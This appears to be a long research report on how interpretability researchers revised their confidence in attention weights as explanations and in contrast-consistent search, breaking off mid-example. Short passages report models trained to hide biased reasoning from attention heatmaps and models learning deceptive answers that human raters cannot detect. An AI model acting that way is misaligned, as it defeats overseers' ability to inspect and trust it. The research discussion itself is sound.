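# How fast interpretability researchers changed their minds after critical results

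## How to tell when a research field has changed its mind

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside neural networks, the trained computer systems behind chatbots, image recognition and most other current AI. Engineers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine how a network behaves. Even the people who build a network mostly cannot say how it reaches an answer. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write that a better understanding could help people monitor an AI system for signs of dangerous reasoning, change its behaviour, predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and extract knowledge that it has and people lack.

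Three interpretability methods raised high hopes before later results undercut them. The first treats attention weights, which set how much each part of the input counts in a later computation, as an explanation of the output. The second, contrast-consistent search, looks for what a model knows without using labelled answers. The third uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to break a network's internal numbers into a large set of parts, each of which is supposed to stand for a concept. To tell how fast researchers changed their minds about these methods, we first need to define a change of mind. Belief revision in a research field is a change in how confident researchers are in a claim or method, as seen in what they say, cite, fund or work on.

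### Why claims about networks are hard to check

When a language model processes the word "Paris", each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from these activations. For example, it might compute a weighted sum of them that is high for city names and low for other words. A probe that works shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, because, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, probes detect correlations.

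To show that it is useful, a new method also has to beat a baseline, which is a simpler method run on the same task. If searching for a dozen swear words finds abusive messages as well as an interpretability tool does, the tool adds nothing on that task.

The hardest distinction is between a faithful explanation, which reflects what produced the output, and one that only looks plausible to people. If an image model labels a photograph "fish", a plausible explanation is that it recognized the fins and scales. In a case that Sharkey and colleagues mention, the model had learned that fingers and fish go together in photographs, so the faithful explanation would be that it responded to the fingers of the fisherman holding the fish.

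Nobody has a true account of how a large network works against which to check an explanation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that evidence for SAE interpretations is thin because there is no "ground truth" for the concepts a language model uses. Toy networks are an exception, because a researcher who writes the weights by hand, or compiles a small program into them, knows the right answer and can see whether a tool finds it. But a tool that works on a toy network may not work on a large model, where plausible explanations are easy to find. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and others on BERT, an early language model, in which human annotators read very different meanings into the same directions in its activations, depending on which collection of text the examples came from.

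Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, and not all use the same ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the usual informal definition of faithfulness to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and criticizes most later work for either repeating it or substituting a particular test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% of the papers claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined interpretability or explainability. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With standards this loose, a critic and a defender can run different faithfulness tests, get opposite results and both be right about what they measured. A critical paper therefore seldom settles an argument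 by itself, and its publication date is weak evidence of when anyone was persuaded.

### Four kinds of evidence, and what is wrong with each

Four kinds of evidence can show that a field has changed its mind: dated public statements, shifts in where groups put their effort, the way later papers cite and use a method, and polls or forecasts. A dated statement by a named person or group is the most direct. On 8 August 2025, for example, Christopher Potts of Stanford wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer, but he was optimistic that in the long run it could. His statement could be quoted as evidence of either lost or steady confidence. He was also writing about the whole field, so the statement doesn't show what he thought of any one method.

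Statements tend to come late as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. It describes a strategic pivot "over the past year", so it dates from the end of the shift. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, looks back on its work on SAEs and says that he did not learn much in the first half of 2024. His recollection cannot establish whether he thought so at the time. Most researchers who lose faith in a topic simply start a different project without saying so publicly, which leaves only hearsay about their change of mind. For example, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports conversations with people who say that SAEs don't work. agarriga calls this an overcorrection but doesn't indicate how many people said so.

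Where researchers put their effort is in one respect better evidence of their views than what they say, because a group that moves its staff to other work has given something up. But effort also depends on funding, fashion and the supply of students, and it changes slowly, because projects begun before a critical result come out after it. Totals for the field can hide a single method's loss of favour, because interest in the field as a whole may be growing. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 papers in the interpretability and analysis tracks of two major natural language processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that a 2025 workshop on the subject drew more than 600 people. Even a clear cut in effort is ambiguous. Deprioritisation, a group's stated decision to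 put less effort into a line of work without calling it worthless, may mean only that something else looks more urgent.

Later papers can show belief in a method by citing it or using it. Citations are easy to count but are poor evidence of belief, because a paper that attacks a method has to cite it, so a successful attack can raise the method's citation count. In a graph of 185,384 papers, Mosbach and colleagues found that others cite influential interpretability work mostly as background, less often for its methods, and least often to compare results. Their graph also leaves out most work posted on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum or on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, and they acknowledge that a vast amount of work on network mechanisms appears in such places. Citation counts therefore miss part of the argument when researchers practice blog-first publishing, which means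 releasing a result on a forum, blog or laboratory website before or instead of peer review.

Use of a method seems a stronger sign of confidence than a citation, but people may use methods they don't trust. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, a method in which interest had supposedly collapsed. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, allowing several answers to each question. Of these, 52.9% said they had picked their explanation method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and only 29.4% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. The sample is small,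 but if similar results hold more widely, a method could stay in use for years after specialists had stopped trusting it.

That leaves asking people what they think, in a poll, or what they expect, in a forecast. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a survey is often the only way to study implicit beliefs, but lists low response rates, misunderstood questions and inaccurate self-reports as drawbacks. No poll of interpretability researchers on attention weights, contrast-consistent search or SAEs seems to exist. The closest is the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022). In May and June 2022, it surveyed people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The analysis covered 327 responses, about 5% of those eligible, and 31% of the respondents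 worked on interpretability and analysis. Half of those who took a side agreed that most research on building explainable models in the previous five years was "on the wrong track". On average, respondents guessed that 36% of their colleagues would agree.

Respondents guessed that 36% of their colleagues were sceptical, but 50% were. That is a reason to distrust anyone's account of what "the field" thinks, including the accounts in papers and blog posts. The survey also suggests that the amount of work on an idea may not show how many researchers support it. 82% wanted NLP to draw more on neighbouring sciences, though respondents had guessed 53%, and Michael and colleagues wondered why so little of that work was being done. The result is imprecise about explanation methods. The dispute over attention was among the debates that prompted the questions, but no question named attention, and some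 respondents could not tell whether "wrong track" meant a wrong question or a wrong answer. A single survey also cannot show when opinion changed.

Mosbach and colleagues polled 138 members of the NLP community from March to June 2024, again about interpretability in general. Those who worked on it, read the most of it or used it most often rated its effect on progress in NLP lower than the rest did, so a poll's result can depend on who answers it. These respondents may know the work better, or they may be judging the average paper while outsiders see only the famous ones.

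Forecasts have an advantage over polls because someone commits to a claim and a deadline in advance. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a prediction market with a deadline of 26 May 2025, let traders bet on a list of achievements drawn up by a known critic of the field. But what a market's price means depends heavily on the rule for settling the bet. Manifold's *Is superposition true?* concerns an idea that underlies SAEs, roughly that networks represent more concepts in their activations than the activations have numbers. A poll will decide that market, and under the guidance to voters, abandonment of the research area is a sign that the answer is no, so the price is partly a forecast of whether researchers will keep working on the area.

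### Reading belief from the text of papers

In *Citations Are Late* (October 2026), Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko tried to avoid these problems by examining the claims in papers. They compared a signal drawn from abstracts with the disruption index, the standard citation measure of upheaval in a field. The index tracks whether later papers cite a given work instead of the older work it built on, and in its usual form it requires five years of later citations.

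Their main test case was the shift from recurrent networks, an older design for processing text, to transformers, the design behind current language models. From 39,116 computational-linguistics preprints from 2013 to 2022, they selected 23,567 on the relevant topic. A small language model read each title and abstract and recorded the type of network, whether the paper assumed that recurrence was the way to process text, whether it contested that assumption, and whether it reported limits of recurrent networks. The model had to quote the words that supported its judgements. The team then calculated the share of papers with each answer per quarter and counted a signal as detected once it stayed more than two standard deviations above its early average for two consecutive quarters.

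The share of papers that assumed recurrence crossed the threshold in the first quarter of 2016. The disruption index could not have registered the mid-2017 transformer paper before the second quarter of 2022, so the text signal led by 6.25 years. In a second shift, from hand-designed image features to deep networks in computer vision (35,265 preprints, 2010 to 2019), it led by 3.5 to 4.75 years.

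Most of that lead comes from the index's own five-year wait, as Ustyuzhanin and colleagues acknowledge. The text signal came five quarters before the breakthrough itself in NLP and one quarter after it in vision. The five-quarter lead is also somewhat doubtful, because the signal that crossed the threshold in 2016 was a rise in papers that assumed recurrence, from around 20% of the relevant total to about 61%. The collapse came afterwards. An observer at the time would have seen recurrent networks at their most popular, and the peak looks like a warning only in hindsight. Open disagreement with recurrence never crossed the threshold in NLP. This suggests that researchers mostly dropped the old assumption without arguing against it, which fits how people generally leave topics.

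Reading the abstracts gave fairly reliable labels. Two people labelled about 100 of the NLP abstracts and agreed closely on which papers relied on recurrence, and the language models matched the final human labels in 88% of on-topic cases. But the study covered only two shifts, both chosen because their outcomes were already well known, so it is only a pilot. Loss of confidence in an explanation method is also a smaller event than the replacement of one network design by another, and it may leave no successor to count. Contrast-consistent search and SAEs cannot yet be compared with the index, because their main claims date from 2022 and later, and five years of citations do not yet exist at the end of 2026. The practice of reading what later papers say about a method, instead of counting how often they cite it, does carry over.

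### Five dates for each episode

No single kind of evidence is enough to show that a field has changed its mind, so this report summarizes each method's history as five dates, based on different kinds of evidence. A lag is the time between any two of these dates.

- The claim dates from its first public version, whether that was a preprint, a blog post or a journal article. The rule makes a real difference: Michael and colleagues released their metasurvey as a preprint in August 2022 and the peer-reviewed version in July 2023, eleven months later.
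- The first published criticism is the earliest public document that gives evidence against the claim, whoever wrote it. A bare expression of doubt does not count.
- The authors' reply is the first public response from the people who made the claim, whether they defend it or give ground. Some authors never reply, and their silence is not a concession.
- The first public change of course is the earliest dated statement in which a person or group reports trusting the method less or working on it less. It sets a latest possible date, because the private change came before it.
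- The change in ordinary use comes when researchers with no part in the dispute begin to handle the method differently, for example by adding a baseline or by no longer presenting its output as an explanation. It is usually a span of months or years, it is the hardest of the five to pin down, and in some cases it has not happened.

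## Attention weights as explanations, 2014 to 2026

The idea that attention weights explain a network's output came out of machine translation. Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a single vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network wrote the translation from it. These systems translated long sentences badly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept a separate vector for every word and let the second network use a different mixture of them for each word it wrote. When both designs were trained on English and French sentences of up to 50 words, theirs scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for the older one.

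### How an attention layer computes its weights

An attention layer makes this mixture in three steps. First, a small trained network gives each word's vector a score for how relevant it is at that point. Next, the softmax function turns the scores into weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are positive and sum to one:

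weight of word i = exp(score of word i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all words

Finally, the layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the products. In a simple text classifier, the last stage of the network receives only this sum.

Suppose a classifier of film reviews is given "a moving film" and assigns the three words scores of 0, 2 and 1. The exponentials of the scores are 1, 7.389 and 2.718, which total 11.107, so the weights are 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. Suppose also that each word's vector has two numbers, the first of which represents praise: (0, 1) for "a", (4, 0) for "moving" and (0, 2) for "film". The weighted sum is (2.66, 0.58). All the praise came from "moving", which also has the largest weight, so a heatmap that shades each word by its weight would correctly suggest why the classifier rated the review positive.

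The heatmap is correct in this example because each vector describes only its own word. Most attention models of the time first ran the text through a recurrent encoder, which reads it word by word and mixes information from the other words into each vector. After mixing, the first numbers of the three vectors might be 2.5, 2.8 and 2.6. With the same weights as before, the weighted sum is 2.72. Swapping the weights of "a" and "moving" lowers it only to 2.55, while without mixing the same swap lowers it from 2.66 to 0.36. Both networks would have the same heatmap, but the output of the one with mixing depends much less on which word has the large weight.

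### Why people read heatmaps as explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues used a recurrent encoder and noted that each word's vector held information about the whole sentence, with a focus on nearby words. They drew grids of the weights, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and wrote that these showed which source positions "were considered more important" for each translated word. A reader who knows both languages can check such a grid. In one, the weights moved ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then back through "Economic" and "European", as French word order requires.

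Other researchers carried the practice over to tasks in which no such check existed. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a hostile film review looks right because a person would have picked the same word. That makes the explanation plausible, but not necessarily faithful to how the model reached its prediction. The practice was also convenient, since attention produces one number per word without extra computation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) quoted a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues to sum up the common view: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models." Jain and Wallace knew of no formal test of this assumption. People on both sides of the later dispute had relied on it. One of the two critics had himself presented a form of attention as interpretable in 2016. Sarah Wiegreffe, who later responded to them, had co-written one of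 the papers they listed as examples, on predicting medical codes from clinical notes.

### The case against attention, February to June 2019

Jain and Wallace, then at Northeastern University, released their paper in February 2019. They reasoned that if attention weights explained predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

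They tested both expectations on ten datasets. Seven required a choice between two labels, such as positive or negative for film reviews, hockey or baseball for newsgroup posts, and diabetes or no diabetes for hospital discharge summaries. Two required answering questions about a text, and one required judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, with an attention layer on top. For comparison, they trained a simple model that encodes each word separately.

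To test the first expectation, they compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and the leave-one-out score measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared how each measure ranked the words using Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Ties aside, a tau of 0.4 means the two rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

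In the LSTM, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. It was 0.37 for the longer film reviews and lowest for the hockey and baseball posts. The average tau between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With the simple encoder, the range for gradients was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM's values were lower because it mixes information across words. Any word in the text may have influenced each vector that receives attention, but the heatmap shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

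"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that Kendall's tau has a weakness here. A long text contains many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking lowers the correlation. But this noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than they did with attention on every dataset except the sentence-pair one.

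To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. They first shuffled the weights of each text at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In many texts, shuffling hardly changed the output even though one word had a large weight. For example, the model scored one negative film review 0.01 on a scale where 1 is positive, and the median change was 0.006.

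They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts in every dataset, the search found weights close to that maximum. In the same film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with both. A reader would explain that prediction differently depending on which heatmap they saw.

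The main exception was the diabetes task. When a discharge summary did indicate diabetes, perturbing the attention weights changed the prediction considerably, probably because a few words were decisive. When the evidence was concentrated in a few words, the weights showed roughly which words the prediction depended on.

The criticism reached medical research almost immediately. In April 2019, *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* applied the same correlation and counterfactual tests to models that read patients' notes. It also tried replacing the learned attention weights with scores from a simple linear model.

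Serrano and Smith (2019) had been working on the question independently and released *Is Attention Interpretable?* in June. Jain and Wallace had asked whether attention reveals which input words matter. Serrano and Smith set a lower bar by asking only whether it reveals which of the vectors entering the attention layer matter to the model's output, regardless of what information the encoder had already mixed into them. They trained models to sort Yahoo questions by topic and to predict the ratings of IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews. Then they set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and checked whether the model's decision changed.

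Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, so the weights carried some information. But in the models with recurrent encoders and two layers of attention, between 84% and 90% of decisions stayed the same whichever item was removed. They found this surprising because those models typically spread their final attention over ten or fewer sentences.

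The next test removed items one at a time, starting with the highest ranked, until the decision flipped. A good ranking of importance should flip it after few removals. Ranking by attention beat a random order. But in every model with an encoder, texts on which a gradient ranking flipped the decision sooner outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models that attended directly to hundreds of words, a flip often required removing a large fraction of them, too many to serve as an explanation.

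The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions flipped much sooner in models that mixed only neighbouring words, and sooner still in models with no encoder, where attention identified the important items about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance and "is by no means a fail-safe indicator". The two sets of experiments support this more careful conclusion better than they support the title *Attention is not Explanation*. They show that attention explains decisions poorly in classifiers with recurrent encoders, but they provide much less evidence about attention in general.

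### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, August 2019

The most direct defence was *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), by Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter, then doctoral students at Georgia Tech. They were convinced by the experiments showing that attention agrees poorly with gradients and leave-one-out scores, but objected to the experiments with altered weights.

One objection was that a network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data had 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so the search could adjust 179 numbers to keep a single output number the same. Its success is unsurprising and does not show that any trained model would produce those weights.

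Wiegreffe and Pinter's second objection concerned the word "explanation". They wrote that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that finding another one does not make the first false. Alternatives are harmless if an explanation only has to be a plausible account of a decision, but then human judges should assess it, which Jain and Wallace had not asked anyone to do. Wiegreffe and Pinter granted that alternatives are a real problem if an explanation has to be faithful, and they designed tests of faithfulness using six of the original datasets and the same kind of LSTM.

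The first test in "Attention is not not Explanation" replaced the learned weights with uniform ones, so that every word counted equally, and trained the model that way. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the true cases without raising false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia. It barely changed on the two news datasets (0.964 to 0.960 and 0.942 to 0.934). The paper concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news datasets as unfit for settling the question. This weakens part of the original evidence, since one of them, the hockey and baseball posts, had produced the lowest correlations of all.

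Next they measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training eight models that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. The weights hardly changed between seeds on short film-review sentences, but they changed a lot on diabetes summaries labelled negative. Very different adversarial weights for those summaries are therefore less surprising than they first appear.

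For the third test, they froze the LSTM's learned attention weights and used them in a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not have helped the simpler model. The table gives that model's F1 with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
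| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the LSTM's weights worked better than the weights the simple model learned itself. Adversarial weights did much worse on three datasets but just as well on anaemia, a result Wiegreffe and Pinter partly attributed to a setting that had left those weights closer to the originals.

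The adversarial weights in the table came from the fourth test, which repaired the flaw they had found in the earlier search. They trained a whole new model to match the original's predictions while moving its attention as far away as possible. For each text it minimized

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

where λ sets how much the second goal counts. This adversary had to use one set of trained parameters for all texts, so it had far less freedom. It still succeeded to a large extent. On all four datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter found models with an average divergence in attention of between 0.41 and 0.51, out of a possible 0.69, and an F1 as good as the original's. On the short film reviews, they could push the attention almost anywhere at no cost. They judged that the original search had considerably exaggerated the effect, but that the curves for most datasets did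 support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate.

The third test is the reply's best evidence for attention, though it does not quite address faithfulness. It shows that the LSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task, because another model can use it. But the LSTM could put high weights on all the right words and still reach its answer mostly through information that the encoder had spread elsewhere. The fourth test does bear on faithfulness, and its result favoured the critics on most datasets.

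### The exchange between the two pairs

The argument began when Pinter set out the theoretical objections in a Medium post, some time between the original paper in February and the formal reply in August. Jain and Wallace joined the online discussion that followed, then uploaded a revised paper that, according to Wiegreffe and Pinter, addressed some of the issues the post raised. In the revision, Jain and Wallace thanked the two critics for helpful comments. In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter thanked Jain and Wallace for engaging actively and for releasing good code, which had made it quick to reproduce and modify the original experiments.

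Jain and Wallace make several concessions in the revised paper but don't say which ones the post prompted. They accept that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the trained attention component, that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, and that gradients are not a "ground truth". They also call the threshold for a strong enough correlation "admittedly subjective". They keep their conclusion that standard attention should not be treated as an explanation.

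Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded the correlation results and the existence of adversarial models, which they said should give pause to anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from attention. In their conference slides they described the results as highly task-dependent. By April 2020 they sounded closer to the critics than the title of their earlier paper suggests. In *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warned general readers that heatmaps can mislead, because the vector for "movie" may be 80% "movie" and 20% other words. They wrote that nobody can say with certainty what attention weights reveal about models in general, and advised researchers to test each model and task separately.

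By then the two pairs of researchers agreed on nearly all the facts. They still disagreed about whether an explanation has to be unique, which further experiments on LSTMs could not have settled.

### From a verdict to narrower questions, 2020 to 2022

Specialists remained interested in attention after the critical papers appeared. In October 2020, twenty months after the first criticism, Bastings and Filippova's *The elephant in the interpretability room* described a "recent surge of interest" in attention as explanation. Much of the new work tried to make attention weights better explanations. Mohankumar and colleagues found that an LSTM's vectors for different words were very similar and trained the network to keep them distinct, while Tutek and Šnajder tied each vector more closely to its own word. *Order in the Court* (2021) credits Jain and Wallace's "influential critique" with inspiring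 a string of such attempts. The number of papers on attention is therefore a misleading measure of the field's confidence in it.

Bastings and Filippova, both at Google, thought much of this effort was unnecessary. They asked what people wanted from attention and who those people were. In most papers, the goal was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Input saliency methods already existed for that purpose. They assign importance by computing gradients, by passing the output's relevance back through the network layer by layer, or by deleting words. They typically cover the whole path from input word to output, whereas attention weights describe one point along it, after information from different words has been mixed. Computing a gradient takes one line of code, and researchers were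 already using gradients to judge attention, so they might as well use the gradients as explanations.

They acknowledged that saliency methods have limits. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything the network saw in training, which may itself change the output, and other researchers had found some of the methods unreliable. They also defended studying what attention does inside a network, under the heading "Attention is not not interesting", and accepted that attention might be useful to other users. In one experiment they cited, attention trained on human judgements helped people finish a task faster.

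By 2022 there was enough literature on this dispute for Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) to survey it alone. *Is Attention Explanation?* listed 28 works from areas whose researchers often did not cite one another. It replied to Bastings and Filippova that a network learns attention anyway, to perform better, so it would be useful if the weights could also explain the network's predictions. It added that the dispute had already prompted work on better methods.

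Vashishth and colleagues found that whether attention weights explain a model's output depends on the task. When a model reads a single text, as in sentiment classification, changing the weights has little effect. When it has to relate two texts, as in translation, changing them badly damages performance, and attention agrees better with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace had included question answering and sentence pairs but not translation, where researchers first used attention heatmaps. Even in translation, the case for attention isn't clear, because Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study in which saliency methods matched words across the two languages better than attention did.

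Neely and colleagues undermined the part of the original criticism that both sides had accepted. They compared attention with five established explanation methods and found only slight agreement among them all. If established methods disagree with one another, attention's disagreement with one of them is not particular evidence against it, and they concluded that researchers should stop using agreement as a test. This objection applies less to Serrano and Smith's removal experiments, because those measured the effect on the model's decision.

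Pruthi and colleagues showed that a plausible attention heatmap can hide a model's bias. They trained models on gender-biased data in which the right answer depended heavily on words such as pronouns, and penalized the models for putting attention on those words. The models kept using the words, but the heatmaps no longer highlighted them, and people who inspected the heatmaps concluded that the models were unbiased.

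Bibal and colleagues reached no verdict. They recommended clearer definitions, common test conditions, and closer study of "effective attention", the part of the weights that affects the output. They also favoured training attention to match human judgements, which mainly makes the heatmaps more plausible, and noted that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. By this point, the answer to "Is attention explanation?" depended on what "explanation" meant and on the network and task. Most of the evidence is against treating attention as a sole and faithful account of what a recurrent text classifier did, though people often find that account sensible. In one of Vashishth and colleagues' experiments, for example, judges agreed closely with one another on whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant. Other networks and tasks have to be tested separately.

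### Dating the change among specialists

Specialists' language shifted unevenly over these years. In March 2022, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* still called attention weights "a direct indication" of what a model treats as most important, but in the same discussion it described the dispute and told researchers to be "extremely careful". *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) said that Jain and Wallace's claim had "surprised the field" and treated the weakness they found as a problem to fix. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) noted that both sides had relied mainly on experiments and analyzed the question mathematically.

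*Semantic Gravity Wells* (January 2026) studied why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. It found that the models gave the words "Do not" the same average attention weight, 0.006, whether they obeyed or failed. It then reminded readers, in a single line, that attention weights are a "routing" signal and do not directly indicate what information a model uses. Researchers doing this kind of work still measure attention, but they no longer present it as the reason for an output.

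Two of the five dates for this episode are fairly clear. The claim dates from September 2014, and the first published criticism came four years and five months later, in February 2019. The start could arguably be moved to 2016, because Bahdanau and colleagues discussed only translation and the general claim spread over the next two years. The lag would then be about three years.

The authors' reply is harder to date, because by 2019 the whole field was making the claim. Bibal and colleagues do not list Bahdanau and colleagues among the participants in the debate. The closest thing to a reply is Wiegreffe and Pinter's paper, six months after the criticism, or Pinter's post, which preceded the paper. The first public change of mind came in the criticism itself, where one of the authors acknowledged that he had previously presented attention as interpretable.

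### Attention maps in medicine since 2024

Non-specialists still present attention maps as explanations. Medicine is a useful field to examine because clinical data featured in the dispute from the start and a misleading explanation could affect a patient. Among papers published since 2024, *An advanced hybrid deep learning framework for high-precision brain tumor detection* makes the claim most plainly: "Decision-making is explainable because attention mechanisms are interpretable", so that physicians can verify and trust the predictions. *Morphology-guided attention networks for explainable skin cancer detection under clinical uncertainty* presents overlays of attention and attribution maps on skin images as evidence that the model is interpretable and as a reason for greater clinical trust. *Q-AVOA-net*, on a classifier of white blood cells, cites attention maps that highlight the edges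 of cell nuclei as support for a "clinically meaningful" rationale. *Graph-Aware and Sequence-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Cancer Detection* uses attention maps to identify which relationships between image patches contribute most to a prediction.

The reasoning in the skin and blood-cell papers is that the highlighted areas are the ones a doctor would look at. This is evidence of plausibility, and people read heatmaps of film reviews the same way before 2019.

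Other medical authors are more careful. *EffAtt-LungNet* includes attention maps of lung tissue but warns that they do not establish which features caused the model's output. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection* uses experts' outlines of lesions to train its model's attention, and compares the result with a gradient-based method. The paper reports that saliency maps of eye images put a noticeable share of their weight on the black border outside the retina. Comparing such a map with an expert's outline can't show whether the map is inaccurate or the model really was using the border.

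Reviews of the medical literature differ on the use of attention as an explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* says that conflating attention weights with importance scores is "common in clinical AI literature" and cites Jain and Wallace against the practice, but also credits attention with "genuine interpretability" for data such as brain-wave recordings. *State-of-the-art performance of deep learning methods for pre-operative radiologic staging*, which covers colorectal cancer, says that attention provides "some inherent explainability", but found only one study that used it. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* reports that many brain-imaging models contain attention layers, but relatively few researchers use the learned maps directly as explanations. Some use separate explanation methods instead, as Bastings and Filippova had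 recommended for text.

These examples show that the practice survives, but not how common it is. Nobody seems to have measured what share of medical papers treats attention as an explanation, or whether that share has fallen since 2019. The 2019 experiments did not refute these particular papers, most of which concern images and use networks that Jain and Wallace never tested. A 2020 survey by Galassi and colleagues warned that findings on attention may not carry over between images and text. But the experiments did show that researchers should not assume attention is faithful without testing it, and the brain-tumour paper makes that assumption. The fifth date, when ordinary use changed, therefore falls between about 2020 and 2022 for researchers who specialize in interpreting language models. In medical imaging, the change was still incomplete more than five years after the first criticism.

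## Contrast-consistent search, 2022 to 2026

The inventors of contrast-consistent search (CCS) hoped to recover a model's knowledge from its activations, even when its output was false. Their aim differed from that of people who read attention heatmaps, who wanted to know why a model had produced its output.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) gave several reasons why training can lead a model to write falsehoods. A model that learns to imitate human writing may repeat common misconceptions. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged may learn to be compelling instead of accurate. If human raters determine the reward, the model may learn to give wrong answers that the raters cannot detect.

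An ordinary linear probe does not solve the last problem, because people have to label its training examples as true or false. They can't do this for questions that are too hard for them, and even on easier questions their labels record what they believe, which may differ from what the model represents as true. Burns and colleagues therefore looked for a method that needs no labels. AI safety researchers call the wider problem "eliciting latent knowledge", after a December 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

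### Contrast pairs, normalisation and the loss

CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. If a model represents truth in its activations, that representation should assign opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues expected few other features of a model to behave this way.

The method begins with contrast pairs. The researcher writes each question out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x+) and once with "No" (x−). One of the two texts is true, but the method uses no labels to show which. The researcher then runs the language model on both and records its activations, usually at the last token.

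The most obvious difference between the two texts is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". CCS removes this difference by normalising each group separately, subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text and doing the same for the "No" texts. Suppose a model had only one activation, whose value was 7 for "Are cats mammals? Yes", 5 for "Are cats birds? Yes", 1 for "Are cats mammals? No" and 3 for "Are cats birds? No". These numbers mainly separate "Yes" from "No". The "Yes" texts average 6 and the "No" texts average 2, so after subtraction both true texts have the value +1 and both false ones have the value −1.

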